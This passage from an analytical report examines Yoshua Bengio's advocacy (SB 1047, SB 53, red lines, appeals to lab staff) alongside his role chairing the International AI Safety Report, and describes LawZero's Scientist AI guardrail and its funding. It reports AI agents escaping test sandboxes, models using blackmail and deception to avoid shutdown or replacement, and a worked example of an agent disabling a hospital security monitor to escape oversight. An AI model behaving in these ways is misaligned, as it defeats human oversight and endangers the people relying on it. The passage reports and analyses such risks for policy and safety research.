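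A year later he backed two much stronger demands within about a month. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. That deadline is now less than four weeks away. The press release identifies Bengio as a "2018 Turing Award Laureate" and quotes him as saying that red lines are a crucial step towards preventing unacceptable risks. It also quotes Maria Ressa, who now chairs the UN's policy-neutral panel with Bengio, so both chairs had publicly supported the demand before the panel's members elected them.

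The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, one week after the Report's first Key Update. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hardin (2026) lists Bengio and Hinton as "AI pioneers" among signatories who ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. In a survey that the institute published the same week, 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults wanted superhuman AI either banned outright or suspended until someone had proved it safe.

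The pause letter Bengio signed in March 2023 asked for six months, while the ban he supported in 2025 would have no end date. His 2023 testimony had already recommended banning powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe", so he did not move steadily from moderation to prohibition. The 2025 statement, which politicians and actors also signed, asked only for a ban, in one sentence.

### The appeals of autumn 2026

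In summer 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. These incidents led to Bengio's busiest period of advocacy as Chair. In mid-September, he told AFP that AI needed guardrails like those for nuclear weapons, with treaties and institutions to enforce them (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

On 23 September he briefed the UN Security Council alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He had also spoken at the Council's debate on AI a year earlier (*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025), but the 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems. His main demand, which had scarcely changed since December 2023, was that developers should have to prove a system's safety to independent experts, both before training and before deployment.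 He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and scientific independence from the companies. When the companies claimed to be trapped in a race, he replied that the race was a choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

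Five days later Bengio published a paper with some of the people he had been criticising. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that it had more than 20 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They warned that AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper cites figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They said the main risks were loss of control, weakened checks on power and changes too fast for society to adapt to, and urged governments to prepare.

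On 8 October, Transformer published Bengio's appeal to staff at frontier AI companies to leave. In *Bengio* (2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", he admitted that he had once engaged in motivated reasoning himself, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He said he did not judge those who stayed and that they had real reasons to, since insiders have information and resources the public lacks. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work could conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

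For three years Bengio had mostly addressed governments. In the essay, he wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time, and he appealed to the staff instead. He described the work of LawZero, the organisation he runs, said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and added that what it and similar groups lacked was time "and people like you". The advice may be sincere and even correct, but unlike anything he told the Senate in 2023, it also serves as a recruitment notice for his own organisation.

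His next letter, on 13 October, was more moderate. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that it called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. The letter's signatories, from 34 countries, also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), the University of Toronto professor David Lie said they had drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security.

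The letter is slightly at odds with what Bengio had written shortly before in the *Financial Times*. According to his website, he attacked the "dangerous myth" that the summer's incidents were only a security problem, which companies could solve by fixing the sandboxes. Much of what the signatories request is better sandboxes. The two positions are compatible if containment allows time for a deeper solution, and a coalition of 400 usually asks for less than its most worried member wants. LeCun, who attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures, did not sign. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

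Bengio has continued his advocacy since then. He appeared in the American news again on 24 November, with a warning in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

### The titles he used

Bengio has kept the Report's name out of his campaigns. The December 2023 statement, the *Science* paper and the publicity for the 2024 and 2025 declarations describe him as a professor, the head of Mila, a Turing laureate or an "AI pioneer". He used similar descriptions before his appointment. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement about extinction from May 2023, lists him as a professor of computer science at Montreal and Mila.

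Bengio deserves credit for not borrowing the authority of a report involving 30 governments, which would have been easy. Leaving out his titles works less well in practice, because other people supply them. When he asked the Security Council for licensing, his text mentioned neither of the bodies he chairs, yet Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, introduced him as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. His home page also lists the 2026 Report in the same news column as the Council speech and the essay about leaving AI companies.

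### Which of these the Report could have endorsed

Bengio's acts of advocacy fall into four broad kinds, and policy neutrality treats them differently. Several documents belong to more than one kind.

| What he did | Examples | Could the Report have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a risk | Loss-of-control scenarios in both Senate documents; the paper on automated AI research | Yes, if it also reported the disagreement among experts |
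| Asked for research | Alignment research in both Senate documents; a third of research budgets in *Science* | Only in part: it may identify gaps in knowledge |
| Asked for binding rules | Proof of safety, licensing, the off-switch, liability insurance, an international containment body | No |
| Asked for a prohibition | Bans in the 2023 testimony; red lines; the Statement on Superintelligence | No |

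The Report regularly describes risks. The one-sentence 2023 extinction statement also recommends that governments act, saying that reducing the danger "should be a global priority", though it reads like a description. A neutral report could say that many experts believe this, but could not make the recommendation itself.

Findings are hardest to separate from advocacy when they concern research. The UK asked for the Report to identify where more research was needed, and a finding that nobody can yet verify a model's goals is close to a request for funding to learn how. It becomes advocacy roughly when someone names an amount or who should pay, as the *Science* paper did.

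The Report can describe how licensing works in aviation and what evidence there is that it would work for AI, but it cannot tell a government to adopt it. Nearly all of Bengio's requests to the Senate in December 2023 were for binding rules of this kind. His appeals to companies and their employees are harder to classify, because "A Right to Warn" asked for no law and career advice is not public policy. Clause 11 might not literally forbid the Report from making either kind of appeal, but ministers seem very unlikely to accept a report that tells OpenAI's staff to resign.

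The superintelligence statement proposes a ban that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe, so somebody would have to decide when that consensus existed. Governments would very likely look to the International AI Safety Report, whose rules require it to state where experts agree and disagree. Bengio has the final say over that wording, so he would be helping to judge whether the world had met the condition for lifting a ban he had personally demanded.

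## Support for California's SB 1047

In August 2024, three months after the Report's interim edition, Bengio campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent the most expensive AI models from causing catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had introduced it that February. Bengio had described what a good law would contain in his statements to the US Senate, but now he was asking named officials to pass a specific bill.

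### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Wiener's bill was aimed at future models, and Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system qualified.

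SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft and misuse before training it, make sure they could shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer planned to test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. Before releasing a model, they would have had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

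Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by an AI system acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

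From 2026 the company would have needed an independent audit every year, and it would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, in addition to damages.

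Suppose that cloud computing costs $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, so that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. Firm A trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations for $110 million, and Firm B trains one with 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations for $95 million. The two models may be almost equally capable, but only Firm A needs a protocol, a shutdown capability and an auditor, and only Firm A risks a penalty of up to $11 million for a first harmful violation and $33 million for a later one. Ordinary liability law still applies to Firm B. If computing prices then fall by a fifth, a new model as large as Firm A's would cost $88 million to train, and the bill would not cover it either.

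Suppose A releases its model for anyone to download and firm C trains it further, which is called fine-tuning. If C uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of $20 million, the result still counts as a derivative of A's model, and A must have taken reasonable care over what such derivatives could do. If C uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of $40 million, C becomes the developer of a covered model and takes on the duties itself.

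A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have been responsible for approving the state's updates to the computing thresholds. Its members could not have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated or an occupation incompatible with their duties, restrictions stricter than the Report's rules for its Chair.

The bill was much weaker than the law Bengio had proposed to the US Senate eight months earlier, because it let developers judge the risk themselves, and the state would mostly have stepped in afterwards.

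### The August campaign

In July, Fortune (2024) described Bengio and Hinton as supporters of the bill. On 7 August, they wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature with Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. (Hinton and Russell were also advisers to the Report.) The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The four pointed out that it did not require a licence or government permission to train or release a model, and did not make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. They thought removing its basic measures would be a historic mistake.

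Bengio and his co-signers acknowledged in their letter that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said "confidently" that the risks were probable and serious enough to make safety testing necessary. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge within years. The interim report had found no expert consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were. The two documents are consistent, because a risk can justify testing even when experts disagree about its size. But a legislator who read only the letter would not have learned how much experts disagreed.

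On 12 August Bengio appeared with Wiener on a podcast, Harris's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to discuss the bill. Three days later he published an article in *Fortune* answering the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked the bill there the week before. A note under the article disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated it. Bengio may well have written every line himself, but by then he was working with Wiener, the bill's author.

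The legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the senator's press release, introduced Bengio and Hinton near the top as "Godfathers of AI" and the two most cited AI researchers of all time. It dated Bengio's two-week-old article to "today", probably because the staff had reused an earlier release. The groups sponsoring the bill were Encode Justice, Economic Security Action California and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is linked to the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction.

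### The opponents and his replies

Li (2024) objected in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, and that its "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. She thought university researchers would suffer most because they depend on such models. She also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

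Bengio replied that the threshold spared startups and smaller companies, and that the shutdown duty applied only to models still under the developer's control. The final text supports him on the second point. It also weakens Li's objection about liability, since a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have broken the rules. Her concern about open models was stronger than he allowed. Although nobody could have switched off a downloaded copy, a company that had to consider what strangers might do with its model could have decided not to release it, and universities would then have lost access.

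Bengio answered that openness is not always good. He cited an open model that people were using on a huge scale to generate child pornography, against its terms of use, and that nobody could now withdraw. He wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks of openness against its benefits, so that the most reckless company would not decide for everyone. He did not answer Li's point about bias and deepfakes.

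In his article, Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, but in the next paragraph he wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The bill's audits would have helped only a little, because an auditor would have checked whether a company had complied with the rules, while the company would still have judged whether its model was safe enough to release.

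Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that the bill was vague and that it regulated models themselves. In their view, governments should instead regulate harmful uses, as they do with other general technologies. Bengio did not name LeCun in the letter or the article, but his point that a released model cannot be recalled is a reply to LeCun. This argument is strong for open models. A company can still change or withdraw a model that stays on its own servers, so the case for acting before such a model is released depends on harm happening too fast to stop.

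Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener on the day of Bengio's letter. The legislature amended the bill substantially in mid-August. The final text required companies to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. In his article, Bengio had hoped for "key amendments" to address some of industry's concerns. The members of Congress acknowledged the changes in a letter of 19 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

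OpenAI preferred federal action, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024). Bengio said he did too, but that Congress was gridlocked. He and his co-signers added that the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending the doctrine under which judges deferred to them.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The signatories of the letter supporting the bill called the claim that startups would leave the state "false". The bill would have covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, so relocating would not have exempted them. The signatories also argued that the bill was less restrictive than comparable rules in Europe and China, and that the large companies had already promised to do much of what it required. That last point implies that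 the bill would have added less of a burden but also less benefit, which would have come mostly from enforcement. Bengio in effect accepted this when he wrote that turning voluntary promises into law would subject companies to the same rules. In an email quoted by Marcus in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he predicted that the law would show that innovation and safety precautions could coexist, but SB 1047 never became law.

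### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

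The first objection is that the bill is too narrow, and the second is that it is too broad. Both can be right only if size is the wrong test, which was roughly Newsom's position. Bengio had defended the same size threshold because it exempted small companies. The example of firms A and B supports Newsom to some extent, since two similar models can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. But any rule based on use is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list its uses in advance.

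Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress. He called for evidence and science and cited the work of the federal US AI Safety Institute, but did not mention the interim report. He then asked Li to lead a group that would propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. According to TIME, its investors included Andreessen Horowitz.

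### Later state bills

On 17 April 2025, less than three months after the report's first full edition, Bengio signed a letter from the nonprofit Fathom (2025) supporting another Californian bill, SB 813. As outlined in the letter, the Attorney General would accredit independent bodies of experts, civil society and industry to write safety standards, and developers who chose to meet them would get certain legal protections. The signatories, who again included Hinton, Lessig and Russell, called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Bengio's support was odd, since he had written the previous August that companies had to move from voluntary commitments to legal ones. He may have thought that independent standards with incentives to meet them were better than nothing after the veto of SB 1047.

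On 27 May 2025, Bengio spoke at an informational hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which was not considering a particular bill that day. He usually kept the Report's name out of his advocacy, but here, on the title slide of *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he listed himself as "Chair of International AI Safety Report". The committee's *Panelist Bios* (2025) also gave him that title.

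Bengio's slides moved from evidence to policy without a clear break. He showed two of the Report's figures, on AI's progress in benchmark tests, along with experiments in which AI systems had deceived their trainers or tried to avoid replacement. He described loss of control as extremely severe but of "unknown likelihood", and appealed to the precautionary principle. On the closing slides he set out the Report's evidence dilemma and then proposed mandatory liability insurance, outside evaluation of risks, protection for whistleblowers and more investment in trustworthy AI. His example of trustworthy AI was Scientist AI, the approach pursued by LawZero, which he launched the following month. He marked one closing point as "From AI Safety Report", which suggests that the rest were his own. No slide stated this, though he may have explained it aloud.

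He supported SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, six weeks later. In a press release from one of the bill's sponsors, Encode AI (2025), he said that advanced AI systems had used blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down, and that the bill was a step towards addressing "severe and potentially irreversible harms". SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047. It protected whistleblowers and required large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, but it did not require them to be able to shut a model down. Wiener based it on the recommendations of the group that Newsom had set up after the veto, so Bengio was supporting a bill that drew on Li's work. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025).

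Bengio's position on New York's RAISE Act is harder to document. The act requires the largest AI developers to have safety protocols for severe risks, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws. The act resembles the California bill Bengio supported, but this does not show that he endorsed it.

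| Date | Occasion | How Bengio was introduced | Role as Chair mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2024 | Letter for SB 1047 | Montréal professor, Turing Award winner | No |
| 12 August 2024 | Podcast with Wiener | Professor, head of Mila, UN adviser, Chair | Yes, in the episode notes |
| 15 August 2024 | *Fortune* article | Professor, scientific director of Mila, Turing Award winner | No |
| Late August 2024 | Wiener's press release | "Godfather of AI", among the two most cited AI researchers | No |
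| 17 April 2025 | Letter for SB 813 | Université de Montréal and Mila | No |
| 27 May 2025 | Assembly hearing | Professor, founder of Mila, Chair | Yes, by him and the committee |
| 9 July 2025 | Statement for SB 53 | Professor, co-president of LawZero, "godfather of AI" | No |

### The effect on the Report's neutrality

None of this broke the Report's rules, because policy neutrality applies to the text and not to the Chair's own campaigns. The podcast notes don't change that, since they list his role as Chair among his other positions and there is no sign that he asked for it to be included.

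Bengio's neutrality became even harder to defend after August 2024. Until then, he had mostly argued that AI was dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and many people who disagree about particular laws can accept both claims. SB 1047 drew him into narrower disputes over whether a cost threshold protects startups, whether regulation drives companies away, and when the danger of an open model outweighs its benefits. A review of how to manage AI risks has to address some of the same questions, so someone who agreed with Li about open models had good reason to be more suspicious of how the January 2025 edition treated them.

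There is little evidence that the campaign did the Report any practical damage. The UK kept Bengio on as chair in January 2025, and neither Li's article nor Newsom's veto message mentioned the Report. The assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (16 July 2025), is more revealing. On its first page, the committee's staff answered critics who thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation by quoting the Report, "led by one of the 'godfathers of AI,' Yoshua Bengio", on the evidence dilemma. A week earlier, Encode AI had published Bengio's endorsement of the same bill.

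The staff quoted the passage fairly, including both halves of the dilemma. They also used it to explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047, so the Report's wording still helped describe both sides. But the legislators saw the Chair's name on both the evidence and the endorsement, and the staff did not tell them in the analysis that the Report took no position on the bill.

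## LawZero and the interests it created

When Bengio endorsed SB 53 in July 2025, the press release identified him as co-president of LawZero, a title he had not held during the SB 1047 campaign. He had launched the nonprofit five weeks earlier, and leading it gave him more at stake than signing letters had. A signatory who turns out to be wrong about AI loses some reputation, but the head of a research organisation has salaries to pay, funders to keep and a technical approach to defend. Bengio's approach looks more valuable the more dangerous ordinary AI agents seem. These interests need not affect his judgement, but they give people a new reason to ask whether they do.

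### The launch and his posts

LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025 as a Montreal nonprofit that would develop "safe-by-design" AI. It already had more than 15 researchers. It said it was founded in response to evidence that the most advanced models were developing dangerous behaviours, including deception, self-preservation and goals their makers had not intended. It aimed to build an AI that could oversee AI agents, speed up scientific discovery and help people understand the risks of AI.

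Bengio was president and scientific director of LawZero at its launch. Sam Ramadori, the chief executive of the technology company BrainBox AI, then joined as co-president and executive director. Bengio is now co-president and remains scientific director. He had also been scientific director of Mila, and is now its "Founder and Scientific Advisor", according to his LawZero biography.

LawZero remained tied to Mila after his move to an advisory post. It started inside the institute, which is now its operating partner. Some of the Report's Secretariat also work at Mila, so the institute helps to run both projects. The same staff don't necessarily work on both, but there is some overlap among the researchers. Sören Mindermann, the second author on the Report's first full edition, also co-wrote the main paper on LawZero's approach, which appeared a few weeks later.

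When LawZero launched, Bengio said it came out of a new scientific direction he had taken in 2023, the year he became Chair. In 2024 he and several colleagues published an early version of the idea in "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?". He was therefore already developing his own remedy while he led the report's first edition, though he had no organisation to fund until the second.

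Bengio mostly kept the Report's name out of his campaigns, but LawZero's biography of him lists him as the Report's Chair. Although any CV would include such a post, prospective donors and recruits learn from it that the head of LawZero also leads the international assessment of the problem LawZero is trying to solve.

### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero calls its approach Scientist AI. In the blog post *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that AI research, particularly his own, had long taken human intelligence as its model. He asked whether it was still wise to imitate people, with their biases and capacity for deception, as machines approached or passed human ability.

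*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative in detail. It says that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very few ways of acting and no goals, resembling an idealised scientist who wants only to understand.

The system has two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories that could explain the data. It gives each theory a probability instead of choosing the best one, which makes the method Bayesian. A theory is more probable if it predicts the data well and less probable if it is long. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

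The world model also has to separate what people write from what is true. Chatbots learn by predicting text, so they can pick up people's errors and motives along with their knowledge. If a thousand web pages recommend a miracle diet, Scientist AI should treat the recommendations as claims to explain, since the diet may work or the people who wrote the pages may be selling it.

The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates how likely a possible answer to a question is to be correct. It averages over all the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. It keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot build a plan from one to the next.

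To use Scientist AI as a guardrail, an operator would have it check each action an AI agent proposed. Since a safety rule such as "do no harm" can mean several things, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one plausible reading. If that probability exceeded a set threshold, the guardrail would block the action.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes to switch off a security monitor. Scientist AI initially assigns a 95 per cent probability to the agent doing routine maintenance and 5 per cent to it trying to escape oversight. New information then shows that no maintenance was due. Scientist AI assigns this finding a probability of 10 per cent if the work is routine and 80 per cent if the agent is trying to escape oversight.

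| | Routine maintenance | Escaping oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance of finding that no maintenance was due | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The two multiplied | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| Updated probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance of serious harm if the monitor goes off | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Contribution to the total risk | 0.007 | 0.148 |

The total risk is about 16 per cent, so with a threshold of 5 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that considered only the likelier explanation would have put the risk at 1 per cent and let the agent go ahead, which is why Bengio wants the AI to consider several theories. But the guardrail would also have allowed the action if the threshold were 20 per cent. Research cannot determine the right threshold, because someone has to decide how many harmless actions they are willing to block to prevent a harmful one.

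### Technical doubts and his replies

AI researchers have discussed question-answering "oracles" for more than a decade, and one standard objection is that answers also affect the world. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the system's choice of forecast determines what happens. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They would also train it on fixed data, with no reward for anything that happens afterwards. This removes much of the incentive to manipulate people, but it makes some answers less useful, since a minister usually wants to know what will happen after she has read the forecast.

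A harder problem is that the safety argument is strongest for a perfectly trained system. In theory each question has a single correct probability, but a real neural network can only approximate it. Bengio and his co-authors expect more computing power to improve the approximation, making the system safer as it grows, but they do not establish how much would be enough. In the hospital example, a network that estimated the risk at 4 per cent instead of 16 would have let the agent switch off the monitor.

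Researchers also doubt that training can make an AI report what it has worked out rather than what a person would say, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio acknowledged that his method does not fully solve this problem. He argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it was highly confident. He also argued that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals by accident, because such predictors are an exponentially small share of those possible. That argument holds only if training does not favour them.

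The paper also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a cleverer agent could find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with companies that have far more money. In the short term, it plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails, though Bengio and his co-authors concede these would not be perfectly reliable. They want to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

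None of this stops someone from turning the system into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, carry out its answers and feed back the results. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that technical solutions alone cannot prevent this, so they also call for legislation and international treaties. By Bengio's own account, then, Scientist AI needs the policies he campaigns for.

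On 2 July 2026, LawZero tried to strengthen the argument with *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue formally that a system trained in this way is very unlikely to develop hidden goals. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers, so it would have no incentive to coordinate them, and it would be penalised for inaccurate probabilities. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concluded that there was no trade-off between safety and accuracy.

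LawZero acknowledged that its case rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. It is now researching such agents. LawZero proposes experiments to test its assumptions, so for now the main support for Scientist AI is mathematical. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

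In an experimental paper from LawZero, Bengio and five colleagues found that existing language models can recognise certain kinds of interference with their internal signals. Developers have used one kind, called dropout, during training, so they discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it was being trained. The finding adds to the worry about current AI but does not show that Scientist AI would work.

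Bengio is more confident than the evidence so far warrants. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he said he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He admitted that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risks share this view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said developers could train an AI to be honest by changing only the training objective and the way they process the data.

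His remedy is also relevant to the Statement on Superintelligence, whose ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superhuman AI was safe. Bengio and his co-authors foresee three uses for Scientist AI, one of which is to help researchers find out whether and how superintelligence could be built safely. The two positions are consistent, and many scientists would like to solve a problem they have warned about. But as Chair, Bengio could then have to weigh evidence that included LawZero's own results.

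### The money

LawZero began with about US$30 million in donations. Be Giant's figure of $40 million is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. At the launch, LawZero thanked the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but did not state how much each had given.

The Gates Foundation then gave LawZero a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. According to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, LawZero did not disclose the amount but said it had now raised more than US$35 million. Some of the increase of about US$5 million may have come from other donors.

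Some of these donors have strong views on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute published the superintelligence statement less than five months after LawZero thanked it for a donation. There is no sign that the money influenced Bengio's decision to sign the statement. He signed the institute's pause letter in 2023, before LawZero existed, and called for bans on unsafe systems that summer.

Government support came next, and the sums discussed were much larger. In February 2026, the month the Report's second edition appeared, The Globe and Mail reported that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to fund LawZero. The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a short news summary, put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million, citing only an unnamed source. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*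 reported that LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking. Canada and Germany also signed a declaration on AI that month. It named LawZero's work as an area for possible cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

The promise led to a much larger one on 16 September 2026, when the two governments announced at the ALL IN conference in Montreal what LawZero (2026) described as a commitment of up to C$300 million. This is a little over US$200 million, consistent with the figure Bengio gave three weeks later when he invited AI company employees to consider other work. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported that LawZero would use the money to hire more scientists, open a Berlin office and secure computing power, some of it in Canada through the companies Hypertec and 5C. He did not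 break the total down by country.

| Date | Who | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and possibly others | About US$30 million in all; individual amounts undisclosed |
| Between June 2025 and January 2026 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed; LawZero's total passed US$35 million |
| February 2026 | Canada, by letter of intent | No official figure; one unnamed source said more than $100 million |
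| 16 September 2026 | Canada and Germany together | Up to C$300 million (just over US$200 million) |

The last two rows should not be added together, because the September commitment probably includes any funding Canada was considering in February. The C$300 million is also an announced maximum rather than an amount paid, so LawZero may receive less. The full amount would be nearly six times what LawZero had raised from donors by the time of the Gates grant.

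This is in tension with LawZero's reason for being a nonprofit, a structure it said at launch would insulate it from "market and government pressures". Having no shareholders protects it from investors who want a quick product, but much less from a government that provides most of the budget and has its own aims. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms", according to Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero says it believes AI should be a global public good.

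LawZero's new funders, Canada and Germany, are also governments that the Report is meant to inform. Both took part in the Bletchley summit, and Germany is a donor to the UN panel Bengio co-chairs. In December 2023, eighteen months before he launched LawZero, Bengio advised US senators that governments should fund nonprofit laboratories of this kind to develop defensive AI. Given the timing, it would be unfair to read that advice as a pitch for the organisation. Similar advice today would be harder to separate from LawZero's interests, whether or not the funding amounts to a conflict.

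In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors had already addressed policymakers directly, hoping to lead them to favour and invest in safer approaches "such as this one". They also referred readers to the Report for a survey of AI's benefits and risks, and the 2026 paper cites the Report on the evidence that models deceive people and try to preserve themselves. Researchers routinely cite their own work, and the Report is an obvious source. But for a government deciding whether to fund LawZero, the Report's account of the danger and the proposed remedy both came from teams led by Bengio.

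### The board and his pay

LawZero announced a board and a global advisory council on 15 January 2026, less than three weeks before the Report's second edition came out. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. According to Goldman, the other members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

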